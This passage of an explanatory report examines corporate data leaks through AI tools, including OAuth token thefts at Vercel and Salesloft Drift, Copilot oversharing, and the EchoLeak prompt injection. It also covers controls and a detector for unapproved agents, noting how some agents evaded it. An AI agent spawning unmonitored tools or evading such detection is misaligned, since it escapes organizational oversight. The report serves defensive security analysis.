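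In March 2023, the same month as the Samsung uploads, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. ChatGPT writes these titles from the content of the chat, so a title could reveal a customer's name or the subject of a dispute. OpenAI said at the time that the fault was in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored data over shared connections. If a user canceled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could remain on the connection, and the next person to use it might receive that answer. The bug also exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix it. There is no sign that any Samsung engineer's chats were among those exposed.

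DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database open to the internet without a password. Wiz, a cloud security company, found it in January 2025 and reported it to DeepSeek, which closed it. The database contained users' chats and secret keys, which work like passwords between programs. Anyone who found its address could have read them, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did before Wiz.

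The table separates the people who could have read the data from those who are known to have done so.

| Case | Who could read it, besides the vendor | Known outside readers | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Nobody, as far as is known | None | A Korean magazine reported it |
| New South Wales, 2025 | Nobody, as far as is known | None | The agency announced it; how it found out is not public |
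| Eindhoven, 2025 | Nobody, as far as is known | None | The city checked 30 days of activity |
| ChatGPT bug, 2023 | Some other ChatGPT users | Users who saw the titles | Users noticed strange titles |
| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Anyone who found its address | Wiz | Wiz found it |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats, 2025 | Anyone with a search engine | People who searched for them | Outsiders found the pages |

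A company whose staff obeyed a ban on putting confidential text into consumer accounts would have faced little risk from any of the last three. But a company that had approved an assistant for such text, and relied on the vendor to protect it, would have been exposed to a bug or an open database despite following its own procedure.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

People found the chats in search engines because anyone could read them. Outsiders can't see a document on a vendor's server, so the public hears about it only if the employer looks for the upload, recognizes it as a leak, and either announces it or fails to keep it secret. Samsung's leaks became public through a magazine and a memo that reached Bloomberg. CISA's sensors flagged its acting director's uploads in 2025, but the public learned of them from Politico's sources the following January.

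Many leaks are never detected. About half of the organizations in BlackFog's survey had no record of what kinds of data left through AI tools, and Eindhoven had usable records for only 30 days. Leaks can also be hard to recognize. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) studied municipal officials who misused personal data in ways unrelated to AI, and found that municipalities struggled to spot the misuse and did not always treat it as a breach. The authority urged them to share their experiences even if that might damage their reputation. An employee who pastes a file into an AI tool to save time looks much less suspicious than one who looks up a neighbor's records, so employers may be even less likely to treat the paste as a breach.

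The duty to report covers only some kinds of data. Privacy law protects information about people, which explains why public bodies appear so often among the known cases. They hold a great deal of personal data and must answer for it publicly. The salesperson's contract consists mostly of prices and delivery terms, so her employer does not have to tell a privacy regulator that OpenAI has them. It may have to tell the customer under their agreement, but that disclosure would probably stay private.

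Official statistics don't fill the gap. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026) counts 39,407 breaches that organizations reported to the Dutch authority in 2025. It warns that AI increases the risk of data breaches because criminals use it to write convincing scam messages, but it doesn't discuss employees who paste data into chatbots.

| Type of breach | Reports in 2025 |
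|---|---|
| Letters | 25,189 |
| E-mail | 4,245 |
| Other | 4,074 |
| Cyberattack | 2,428 |
| Data in the wrong customer's account or file | 2,020 |
| Data published by accident | 688 |
| Lost device or papers | 419 |
| Wrongly set access permissions | 344 |

Chatbot uploads have no separate category, so most are presumably counted under "other". Eindhoven's report counts once, as would a report of a single lost USB stick. The numbers also depend on reporting rules. Since 2024 the authority has let more organizations report many breaches at once, mostly misdirected letters, and the total has risen.

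A rough comparison suggests how much goes unreported. In TELUS Digital's survey, 31% of American employees who used AI assistants had entered personal data into a public one. If a million Dutch office workers use assistants, which is probably too low, and the same share have done this, that is 310,000 people. There would be about 76 of them for every report under "other" in 2025, even if all those reports concerned chatbots. The survey covers more than one year, one report can cover many employees, and a colleague's name in an e-mail does not call for a report, but none of these seems likely to explain so large a difference.

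The authority also received 1,376 tips from the public in 2025. It uses such tips to check whether organizations have reported their breaches. A typical tip concerns a web page where anyone can read a list of customers' orders. People outside the organization and the vendor can't see a spreadsheet in a former colleague's ChatGPT history, so they can't send a tip about it.

The filtering distorts the mix of known cases as well as their number. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff across an industry cause 1,000 leaks to vendors in a year and share five chats that search engines list. Employers notice 2% of the leaks to vendors, and one in 20 of those becomes public, which makes one known case. Strangers find and publicize three of the shared chats. Someone counting news reports would see four leaks, three of them open to the whole internet, and might conclude that most AI leaks end that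 way, when only about 0.5% did.

Old cases can also reappear as new ones. OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, is dated June 2026 but describes the 2023 leaks, so anyone counting entries by date would put them in the wrong year. The entry, which the monitor labels as AI-generated, also mentions problems under the GDPR, the European privacy law, although the 2023 reports were about source code and factory data.

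"No known harm" is therefore weak evidence that a leak did no harm. Harm may also come later, if an attacker gets into the account that holds the copy. The Dutch authority counted 1,742 attacks in 2025 in which criminals took over accounts such as mailboxes, up from 607 in 2024.

Even when criminals use leaked data, victims can rarely tell where it came from. In 2025, customers of Rituals, a cosmetics company, received scam e-mails on their birthdays offering a gift in return for a small shipping fee. Rituals investigated with outside specialists and concluded that the criminals had taken the addresses and birth dates from leaks elsewhere. The New South Wales spreadsheet also contained addresses and birth dates. If one of the 2,031 applicants receives a convincing birthday scam, neither the applicant nor the agency is likely to find out whether the upload contributed to it.

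## Leaks through AI tools connected to company accounts

Samsung's engineers and the temporary worker in New South Wales each chose what to send. An employee who connects an AI tool to her work account, as the salesperson did when she clicked "Allow" for the mail-sorting product, grants access only once. The tool can then fetch documents without her involvement, including ones she would never have pasted into a chat window.

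When an employee connects an AI tool to her work email, the tool's vendor stores on its own servers an OAuth token that gives access to her mailbox. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by Trend Micro, which sells security software, explains that thieves want these tokens because they work without a password and keep working after the employee changes it. Many tokens cover mail, files and calendar together, and companies rarely review them after the employee approves access.

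The vendor has the tokens of all its users, so one break-in there can open accounts at many companies. Each company's risk grows with every product its staff connect. If each vendor had a 2% chance per year of losing its tokens (an invented figure), a company whose staff had connected five products would have about a 10% chance per year of a theft through at least one of them. With 20 products, the chance would be about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). Where employees can approve access themselves, the security team may not know how many products are connected.

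### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel runs websites and applications for other companies. Its customers store "environment variables" with it, the settings an application reads when it runs. Some are harmless, such as a site's public address, while others are database passwords or keys to a payment service. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read it back, but in early 2026 this protection was off by default and customers had to turn it on for each variable. Trend Micro argues that few people will use a protection they must switch on separately for every secret.

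Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents, released a consumer product called AI Office Suite in June 2025. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes it as a workspace where agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee apparently signed up with a company Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, Vercel's own settings "appear to have allowed" the employee to grant such broad access.

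In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud hosting service. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the AWS environment and the consumer product. But the intruder had probably already copied some users' tokens, which Context.ai realized only in April, after Vercel contacted it. Shutting down the servers would not have made those copies useless, because Google accepts the tokens for a Google account until they expire or somebody withdraws the permission.

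The attacker appears to have used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds staff mail and files. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into one of the company's internal environments. The attacker then listed customers' variables and read ones not marked as sensitive.

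How the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account is not public. The possible routes Trend Micro suggests include company sign-on, credentials found in the employee's mail or files, and another connected tool. Vercel declined to answer CyberScoop's questions for its article *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the company encrypts all the customer data it stores. Encryption in storage protects data if someone steals the disk, but it would not have stopped this theft. The system decrypts ordinary variables for any account with permission to read them, and the attacker was using such an account.

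Vercel announced the breach on April 19, 2026. One customer then wrote that OpenAI had warned them on April 10 about a leaked key that had never existed outside Vercel. If that is right, at least one stolen key had leaked nine days before the announcement. This is only one person's report, though, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the leak at the time.

On April 22, after a wider search of its logs, Vercel said it had found a few more affected customer accounts, along with some accounts whose signs of compromise did not seem to come from its systems. It has not published a total. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters, a known hacking group, offered the stolen data for $2 million, but an analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an imposter. Vercel closed the case on October 16, 2026, after finishing all remediation work.

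The origin of the break-in at Context.ai is less certain than many accounts suggest. Hudson Rock, which sells data about computers infected with password-stealing software, found that one such program, Lumma Stealer, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The employee had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* calls this the "highly probable" entry point because the timing fits and the company's database contains no other infected computer at Context.ai, but that evidence is circumstantial. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* treats the link as unconfirmed. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement as one of its sources, but the statement doesn't mention malware.

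Hudson Rock also noted that the infected employee had access to Context.ai's own Vercel account. Context.ai was a Vercel customer, as Rauch confirmed in a statement quoted by The Stack. But the settings pages in the employee's browser history belonged to Context.ai's project, so they would have exposed Context.ai's secrets but not those of other customers. Both companies say the attacker entered through the Google account.

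| Step | Vercel | Context.ai | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on a Context.ai employee's computer, February 2026 | No comment | No comment | Hudson Rock found the infection; its role is unproven |
| Break-in at Context.ai, March 2026 | Named it as the origin of the incident | Confirmed the intrusion; token theft "likely" | No separate evidence |
| "Allow All" granted with a company account | Said only that an employee used the tool | Reported it as apparent | OX Security said the employee had signed in through a browser extension |
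| Vercel's settings permitted the grant | No comment | Reported it as apparent | No separate evidence |
| Takeover of the employee's Google account | Confirmed | Said a stolen token appears to have given access | No separate evidence |
| Theft of customers' variables | Confirmed from its logs | No comment | One customer reported a leaked key |

The claim about Vercel's settings therefore comes only from Context.ai, which had an interest in sharing the blame. But it is plausible, because the stolen token probably wouldn't have worked if Vercel had blocked the product. The Hacker News (2026) later reported that it was unclear whether Vercel had approved the employee's use of the tool. Without approval, this was shadow AI, but if Vercel did approve it, somebody accepted "Allow All" for a consumer product that the company had no contract for.

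The customers whose variables the attacker read had no dealings with Context.ai. Suppose the manufacturer ran its ordering website on Vercel and stored the database password as an ordinary variable. Even if its staff followed every rule on AI tools, an attacker might have obtained the password because a Vercel employee had clicked "Allow". Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects would not be enough. They had to replace the exposed passwords and keys because stolen copies would still work.

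Vercel made new variables sensitive by default the day after the announcement. It has since replaced the switch with a choice between two types, described in its *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. A customer's team members can read a "Config" value after saving it, but not a "Secret".

### Salesloft Drift

Eight months earlier, in August 2025, an attacker had used stolen tokens against hundreds of companies at once. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records, and some had also connected it to their e-mail.

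According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' systems. CyberScoop reported at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems between August 8 and at least August 18. The attacker queried customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases were presumably a good place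 to look, since people asking for technical help sometimes include a password. On August 9 the attacker also used Drift tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, but they did not necessarily all lose customer records. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that the breach exposed one e-mail account but not its Salesforce data. Restricting which accounts a tool can access limits the damage even when the vendor's security fails completely. Google pointed out that the attacker could not have reached any mailbox that a company hadn't connected to Drift.

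Salesloft's customers seem to have used Drift as ordinary business software, so shadow AI doesn't explain these thefts. A company could have reviewed Salesloft carefully in 2024, signed a good contract and still lost data in 2025. A review can't predict a break-in a year later, but it can determine how much data the supplier can read.

Neither attack depended on anything peculiar to AI. Jaime Blasco, technology chief of the security company Nudge Security, told The Hacker News after the Vercel breach that it had not required a new AI technique. Blasco thought AI agents made the problem worse because their vendors tend to be young companies that hold broad permissions from many customers. These permissions may be broad because an assistant gives better answers the more it can read, so its vendor has a reason to ask for everything and the user has a reason to agree. A payroll service, by contrast,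 has no use for an employee's mailbox. IBM's 2026 study also found that compromised APIs, applications and plug-ins were a common way into AI systems.

### Copilot and files that everyone can open

A company can also expose files to its own staff through an assistant it has approved. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the mail and documents in the company's Microsoft account. It searches only what the person asking already has permission to see, but many permissions are much broader than anyone intended.

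Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site with sensitive personnel documents that someone has opened to all employees. Nobody notices for years, because people would have to browse to the site to find it. With Copilot, the documents turn up when somebody asks a matching question. Microsoft calls oversharing the "single largest" data security risk in deploying Copilot, although its deployment blueprint describes it more mildly as "one of the most common" risks. Microsoft sells software that finds overshared files, so it gains if customers worry about them, but it is unlikely to exaggerate a drawback of its main AI product.

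*From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024), a blog post by a Microsoft employee, describes a worker who asks Copilot about the company's structure and gets confidential details of a coming reorganization. The post lists common causes of oversharing, including sites open to the whole organization, sharing links that default to everyone, and folders whose permissions don't match those of their site. It presents the story as an illustration and names no company where it happened.

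An AI assistant can make employees much more likely to see sensitive files without changing any permissions. In an example with invented numbers, all 5,000 employees of a company can open a file of everyone's salaries. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of finding it by browsing, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. If asking Copilot about pay raises each employee's chance to 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one sees the file within a year is over 99%.

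It is debatable whether this counts as a leak, because the permissions allowed the employee to read the file, but nobody had ever decided that warehouse staff should see the salaries. The same access would help an outsider who had stolen one employee's login. They could ask the assistant for information instead of having to search through folders, as the Vercel attacker searched through variables.

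### Confidential labels and an outside attack

Companies can attach a label such as "Confidential" to a message and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. On January 21, 2026, Microsoft identified a fault that made this protection fail for some e-mail. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Copilot Chat summarized messages labeled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders, even where a DLP policy should have prevented it. Inboxes were not affected, but a sent reply often includes the message it answers. Microsoft attributed the fault to a coding error and has since corrected it.

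Microsoft told Windows Report that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). The claim is credible because the assistant was summarizing messages for the people who had written them. According to a news story on GMX, a notice about the fault appeared on a support dashboard for health service staff in England, and the service said patient information had not been exposed.

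The control failed, but there was no known leak. The failure still matters to companies that rely on labels. A lawyer who marks a draft as confidential may want to keep its wording out of a summary that somebody later forwards. The company had set the policy correctly and would probably not have noticed that Copilot was not applying it.

EchoLeak, a form of prompt injection, was more serious because it could have let an outsider obtain a company's data through Copilot. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity in its entry in the public register of software flaws, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). The rating reflects that an attacker needed no account at the company and the victim did not have to do anything.

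Researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft says there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. Because the fix was made on Microsoft's servers, customers had nothing to install, but they also had no way to find or close the hole themselves while they waited, except by limiting what Copilot could read.

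### Agents that create more tools

A company can list products such as Drift and Copilot, but an AI agent on an employee's computer can create tools that have no vendor and appear in no inventory. Canale and Soulis describe agents that install software packages, write and schedule scripts, and start MCP servers that give them more tools.

If the salesperson asks an agent for a weekly list of late deliveries, it might write a script that searches her mailbox every Monday and saves the results in a shared folder. She didn't sign up for anything, so there is no supplier to review, and the script may still be running after she has forgotten about it. If the script also sends her messages to a language model, customers' contracts go to that model's vendor every week.

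Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, in which the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyze, rose from 27% to 65% in little more than a year. They argue that unapproved software could now multiply in a new way, because some of the tools that agents create can create more tools without human involvement.

In the model, each employee in an organization without agents adopts κ unapproved tools per month. A share δ of the existing tools disappears each month, because the organization finds and removes them or because people stop using them. Once everyone who will adopt such tools has done so, the total levels off at κ/δ per employee, where as many tools disappear as arrive.

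With agents, each user creates ρ tools per month, a much larger number than κ. A share φ of the existing tools are themselves agents, and each of those creates σ new tools per month. If X is the current number of unapproved tools and A the number of employees using unapproved agents, the number next month is:

(1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A

If σφ is smaller than δ, the total still levels off, at ρ/(δ − σφ) per employee when everyone uses agents. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially, like a debt whose interest exceeds the repayments. Whether the total levels off or grows does not depend on how many people the organization employs.

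The table adapts Canale and Soulis's illustrative figures. Each employee adds 0.05 tools per month without agents and 0.5 with them. σφ is 0.1, as it would be if a fifth of the tools were agents and each made a new tool every two months. For simplicity, everyone starts in the first month, whereas Canale and Soulis let adoption rise gradually.

| Unapproved tools per employee | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
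|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, 5% disappear each month | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Agents, 5% disappear each month | 8 | 48 | 177 | No limit |
| Agents, 15% disappear each month | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Tripling the rate at which tools disappear stops the explosive growth in their number but still leaves ten times as many as there were before agents. An organization would have to find the tools before it could deliberately raise that rate.

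Canale and Soulis state that their model measures nothing. They don't claim that any organization is above the threshold, and they know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agents' tools create more tools. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, which leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating. The evidence that agents are spreading comes partly from vendors' surveys and analysts' predictions. One of those predictions, from the research firm Gartner, is that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027.

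The result depends heavily on how long the tools last. Many scripts that an agent writes are probably useful only once. If people abandon half of all such tools within a month, δ is at least 0.5. If a fifth of the tools are agents, each agent would then have to create more than 2.5 new tools per month to cross the threshold. That seems like a lot for scripts that most people write to avoid a chore.

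Counting an abandoned tool as gone understates the security risk, however, because a script can keep running on its schedule after its owner has lost interest, and a token can remain valid for a product that nobody uses. The model also counts a script that renames photographs the same as one that can read every customer's contract. The risk of a leak depends more on what the tools can access than on how many there are. A company with ten unapproved tools per employee, none of which can reach mail or passwords, may be safer than one where a single employee has clicked "Allow All".

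## Which controls reduce leaks

Employers have four main approaches, and each addresses a different kind of leak. A control that stops the salesperson from pasting a contract, for example, does not prevent leaks through a mail-sorting product that can already read her mailbox.

| Approach | How it works | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and blocking | A filter on the company's network or laptops refuses connections to listed AI sites | Use of well-known assistants on company machines | Phones and home computers, unlisted tools, AI features inside approved software |
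| An approved tool on enterprise terms | The employer buys accounts with a contract and administrator controls | Staff who used private accounts for lack of anything else | Staff who prefer their own tool; data that belongs in no assistant |
| DLP at the moment of pasting | Software inspects text and files before they leave, then warns or blocks | Card numbers, identity numbers, labeled files | Confidential sentences with no pattern, photographs, devices without the software |
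| Limits on connected tools | Administrators decide which mail, files and systems a tool may read | Much of the damage when an attacker steals a token | Text that staff paste themselves; tools nobody has found |

### Bans and blocking

Blocking is the use of software to enforce a ban. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian infrastructure operators, and these interviews are a good source on what blocking achieves. Ten of the operators supply water and sewerage services, ten supply energy and seven provide communications. Twenty-two of them have between 101 and 5,000 employees.

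Only one operator in the study reported no unapproved AI use, and it credited a block it put in place early in ChatGPT's rise. The operator could report only what it could observe, which probably leaves out use on personal phones.

A few other operators also blocked every unapproved tool, some only after supplying an alternative. All 27 blocked DeepSeek, following government advice. So even managers who dislike blocking will block a single product, at least when the government advises it and staff have plenty of other tools to use.

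Most interviewees doubted that strict blocking could end unapproved use. Several said employees could switch to personal devices, and some compared a ban on generative AI to a ban on pens or phones. One said that once use moves to personal devices, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". These are opinions, mostly from senior managers, and only one of the 32 interviewees worked in security and risk. Nobody had measured how many employees switch to their phones after a block. Some operators also held back for the weaker reason that they had not yet seen enough harm to justify a ban.

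Nine in ten organizations block at least one generative AI application, according to a figure from Netskope, a cloud security vendor, in BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*. Blocking a few applications can cover most of the sensitive data that staff enter. In Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026), six applications account for 92.6% of the sensitive data the company found in prompts. But those six are the ones people use when they have a free choice. If an employer blocks them, some staff will move to one of the many others. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's software for discovering cloud applications lists more than 31,000 of them and can't discover one that isn't in its catalog.

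### A model in which bans achieve almost nothing

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, modeled what happens when employees use personal AI accounts for work and concluded that prohibiting this leaves residual risk close to the baseline. Other researchers have begun to quote the result.

The model starts with published guidance on managing AI, such as NIST's AI risk management framework. If fully enforced, this guidance would cover about 92% of the risks (a figure implied by the paper's results), but it was written for AI systems that the organization owns. Bello and Hastings assume that an employer can enforce only a quarter of it on accounts that belong to employees. The starting gap, which they call the Framework Gap Index, is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.92, or 0.77. It is the share of risks that the enforceable guidance leaves uncovered, not the probability of a leak.

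Technical controls then close part of the gap. The model recognizes seven families of them:

- software that maps where sensitive data is stored
- DLP
- web filters
- checkpoints between staff and cloud services
- software that checks the settings of online services
- identity and access management
- management of permissions in cloud systems

The formula for what remains is:

remaining gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × active families / 7)

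The 0.90 means that technical controls can close at most 90% of the gap, so a company with all seven families would still have 10% of it left. Bello and Hastings define five maturity levels based on which families are active. The last column below gives the result of their formula for each level.

| Level | What the employer adds | Active families | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | A written ban | 0 | 0.77 |
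| 2. Awareness | Limited mapping of sensitive data | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | DLP and web filters | 3 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | Cloud checkpoints, settings checks, identity and access management | 6 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | Management of cloud permissions | 7 | 0.08 |

For Level 3, three of seven families is 0.43, and multiplying that by 0.90 gives 0.39, so the controls close 39% of the gap and leave 61%. Multiplying 0.77 by 0.61 gives 0.47.

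The model's baseline is an employer with a ban and no technical controls, so at Level 1 the formula multiplies 0.77 by one and prohibition leaves the gap unchanged. The calculation does not include how employees respond to bans. An employer that enforced its ban with a web filter would have one active family and a gap of 0.67, the same as at Level 2. The Level 1 result therefore describes an unenforced rule and is not evidence about blocking. In BlackFog's survey, 35% of security decision-makers said they had an unenforced rule for prompts.

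The formula can't rank the four approaches either. It gives every family of controls the same weight, so a web filter counts as much as DLP. It leaves out approved tools because Bello and Hastings put numbers only on technical controls. They discuss training, accountability and approved alternatives in words because they thought any number for those effects would be false precision.

Bello and Hastings assumed the 0.25 and 0.90 values rather than measuring them. Varying the first from 0.15 to 0.40 moved the Level 3 gap between 0.53 and 0.39. More controls always helped, but the formula guarantees that for any inputs. They say the model shows the direction of the effect, not its size. They also model three outcomes, including the risk of a data leak, but don't publish the weights behind them. Working backward from their overall score suggests that all seven families together improve those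 outcomes by about 60% on average, less than the 90% by which the gap shrinks.

### Supplying an approved tool

Most of the Australian interviewees who wanted less unapproved use hoped to achieve it by providing an approved substitute, usually Microsoft Copilot. Their main reason was that staff who get no tool from their employer will find one themselves. One participant expected that "by giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less". A substitute also gave managers an alternative to offer staff who asked for ChatGPT or Claude. One operator told them that Copilot let them switch on some of the same models. Another planned to cancel people's own subscriptions once Copilot arrived. Cost was often the obstacle, because the employer pays for an approved assistant but not for a private account.

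An approved substitute also puts what staff paste under enterprise terms, but staff can still enter information that should stay out of any assistant. Approved tools were involved in 77% of the exposures in BlackFog's survey.

Providing an approved tool does not end the use of unapproved ones. Several operators said staff had started with unapproved tools and kept using them after the approved one arrived. One blamed inertia, and others said staff went elsewhere when the approved tool lacked a feature or was hard to get. Age may also matter. In the IBM-sponsored survey, 35% of office workers aged 18 to 24 said they were likely to use only personal AI applications, compared with 14% of older workers.

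The evidence above does not measure how much unapproved use falls when an employer supplies a tool, but Netskope's traffic records offer a rough before-and-after comparison. From October 2024 to October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their organization rose from 25% to at least 60%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some people used both kinds of account.

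The share of users with personal accounts fell sharply, as the interviewees hoped, but the number of people using them may not have fallen. Suppose 78 of a company's 100 AI users use personal accounts. A year later the company buys an enterprise assistant, and 66 colleagues who had never used AI sign up. If the original 78 keep using their personal accounts, the share still falls to 47% (78 of 166). Netskope's records also cover its customers as a whole, including those that bought no tool, and don't capture AI use on employees' phones.

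Over the same period, incidents of staff sending sensitive data to AI applications more than doubled, to an average of 223 per organization per month, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*. Part of the increase may come from heavier use or from customers turning on more detection rules, as probably happened with Zscaler's figures. Still, it suggests that moving people to company accounts is not enough to keep sensitive data out of prompts.

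A company could test this at fairly low cost by giving the assistant to half its departments in January and the rest in July. It would count connections to personal accounts in both halves each month and survey staff anonymously about AI use on their phones. By June, the difference between the halves would be a reasonable estimate of the assistant's effect, provided the company had not put the most eager departments first.

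### DLP at the moment of pasting

Of the four approaches, only DLP inspects the text. When a rule matches, the software can log the paste, show a warning, prompt the user for a reason or block it. Some of the Australian operators use the gentler settings. One shows a splash screen warning staff not to share sensitive data, and another uses software to nudge them toward the approved tool.

DLP was one of the main ways these operators found out about uploads. One operator recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 217 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a month, so most alerts presumably get less time.

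Many alerts from software that scans prompts for confidential information will be false alarms, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff send 20,000 prompts a day and 100 contain something confidential. If the software catches 60 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,900, or 398, only 60 of the day's 458 alerts (13%) are real. Employees who see warnings that are wrong about seven times out of eight will learn to click through them. If the company blocks flagged prompts instead, it interrupts nearly 400 legitimate tasks a day to stop 60 confidential prompts. Narrower detection rules reduce the false alarms but miss more confidential prompts.

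DLP therefore works best on data with a recognizable form. CB Financial Services, a US community bank, reported a leak to the securities regulator in May 2026. According to Bello and Hastings, an employee had uploaded customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. DLP could probably have recognized this data, but the employee used a personal device, where the bank's software would normally not be running.

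The bank responded by blocking unapproved AI sites and tightening access to its data. Blocking sites on its network would not have stopped an upload from a personal device, but tighter access might have if it had kept the employee from opening or exporting the records.

### Limits on what connected tools can read

Administrators can also limit software that reads data on an employee's behalf. They can require approval before any product connects to company accounts, a setting Vercel apparently didn't use, and restrict what an approved product reads. Some of the Australian operators went further and switched off agent functions, or the option for staff to bring their own license, but left ordinary chat available.

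Such limits reduce the damage from a stolen token, as they did for some Drift customers, but they also make the product less useful.

An assistant can also reveal information that no single file contains. One interviewee gave the example of AI analysis that shows what a colleague earns without breaking any access rule. Suppose a manager can open two monthly budget reports, which put the department's annual payroll at $1,150,000 in March and $1,240,000 in April, and one person joined in between. The new employee's salary is $90,000. A patient reader could work this out too, but an assistant does it in answer to a casual question. File permissions don't prevent this, because the manager is allowed to read both reports.

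Limits also need regular checking. One participant complained that vendors change the model inside their products whenever they want, and another that suppliers' changes may not meet the operator's security standards. Britain's NCSC has said that agents need an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*. Shutting down a connected product effectively also requires revoking its tokens.

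### Finding agents that nobody approved

An administrator can't limit a tool without knowing that it exists. The Australian interviewees reported no unapproved agents. Either there were none or their monitoring software didn't recognize them. One interviewee said that staff built their own systems for searching documents with a language model, and that managers heard about these only when somebody wanted to share one.

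Software inventories miss home-made agents, which can be scripts of a few dozen lines. Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, a program for Windows laptops that looks for any process that both connects to one of 184 known AI addresses and runs commands. It also checks for other traces, such as settings files and models running on the laptop. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice that they have to acknowledge, but it never blocks anything. It ignores browsers on purpose, so it would not detect the salesperson pasting her contract.

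Canale and Soulis tested the detection method on a single laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't agents, such as a program that only sends text to a model, and nine harmless programs. Most of the agents kept a connection open to a real AI service, using an invalid key so that no prompt went out, and repeatedly ran a harmless command. Of the harmless programs, three were exact copies of agents except that they connected to a website unrelated to AI, five did routine programming tasks, and one had inherited a setting that pointed to an AI service. For comparison, they also ran two simple rules that flag any program with a suspicious pattern of connections and commands, whatever it connects to. They ran everything five times and counted a program as flagged if a method flagged it in most of the runs.

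| What was running | Number | Agent Detector flagged | Simple rules flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic agents | 12 | 12 | 9 and 10 |
| AI components | 3 | 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Harmless programs | 9 | 0 | 4 and 4 |

The simple rules flagged all three harmless copies, because the copies differ from agents only in the address they connect to. Agent Detector's score is less impressive than it looks. It missed two of the 12 agents in two of five runs. With administrator rights it found 11 of the 12, but the difference came from timing, not the extra rights. Canale and Soulis also report that they had corrected the program twice after earlier rounds of the same test. With numbers this small, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about a third, even with no false alarms in nine cases.

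Three other agents went completely undetected. One reached its model through an intermediary website that wasn't on the list, one finished its five-second run before the scan, and one ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop.

Timing is the larger problem, because the program normally scans once an hour. Canale and Soulis scanned an agent that opened its connection only now and then, and caught it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. At that rate, eight hourly scans would almost certainly catch an agent that worked all day. But if a script runs for five seconds every working day, the chance that an hourly scan coincides with it is about 0.14% a day, and less than 30% over a year of 250 working days.

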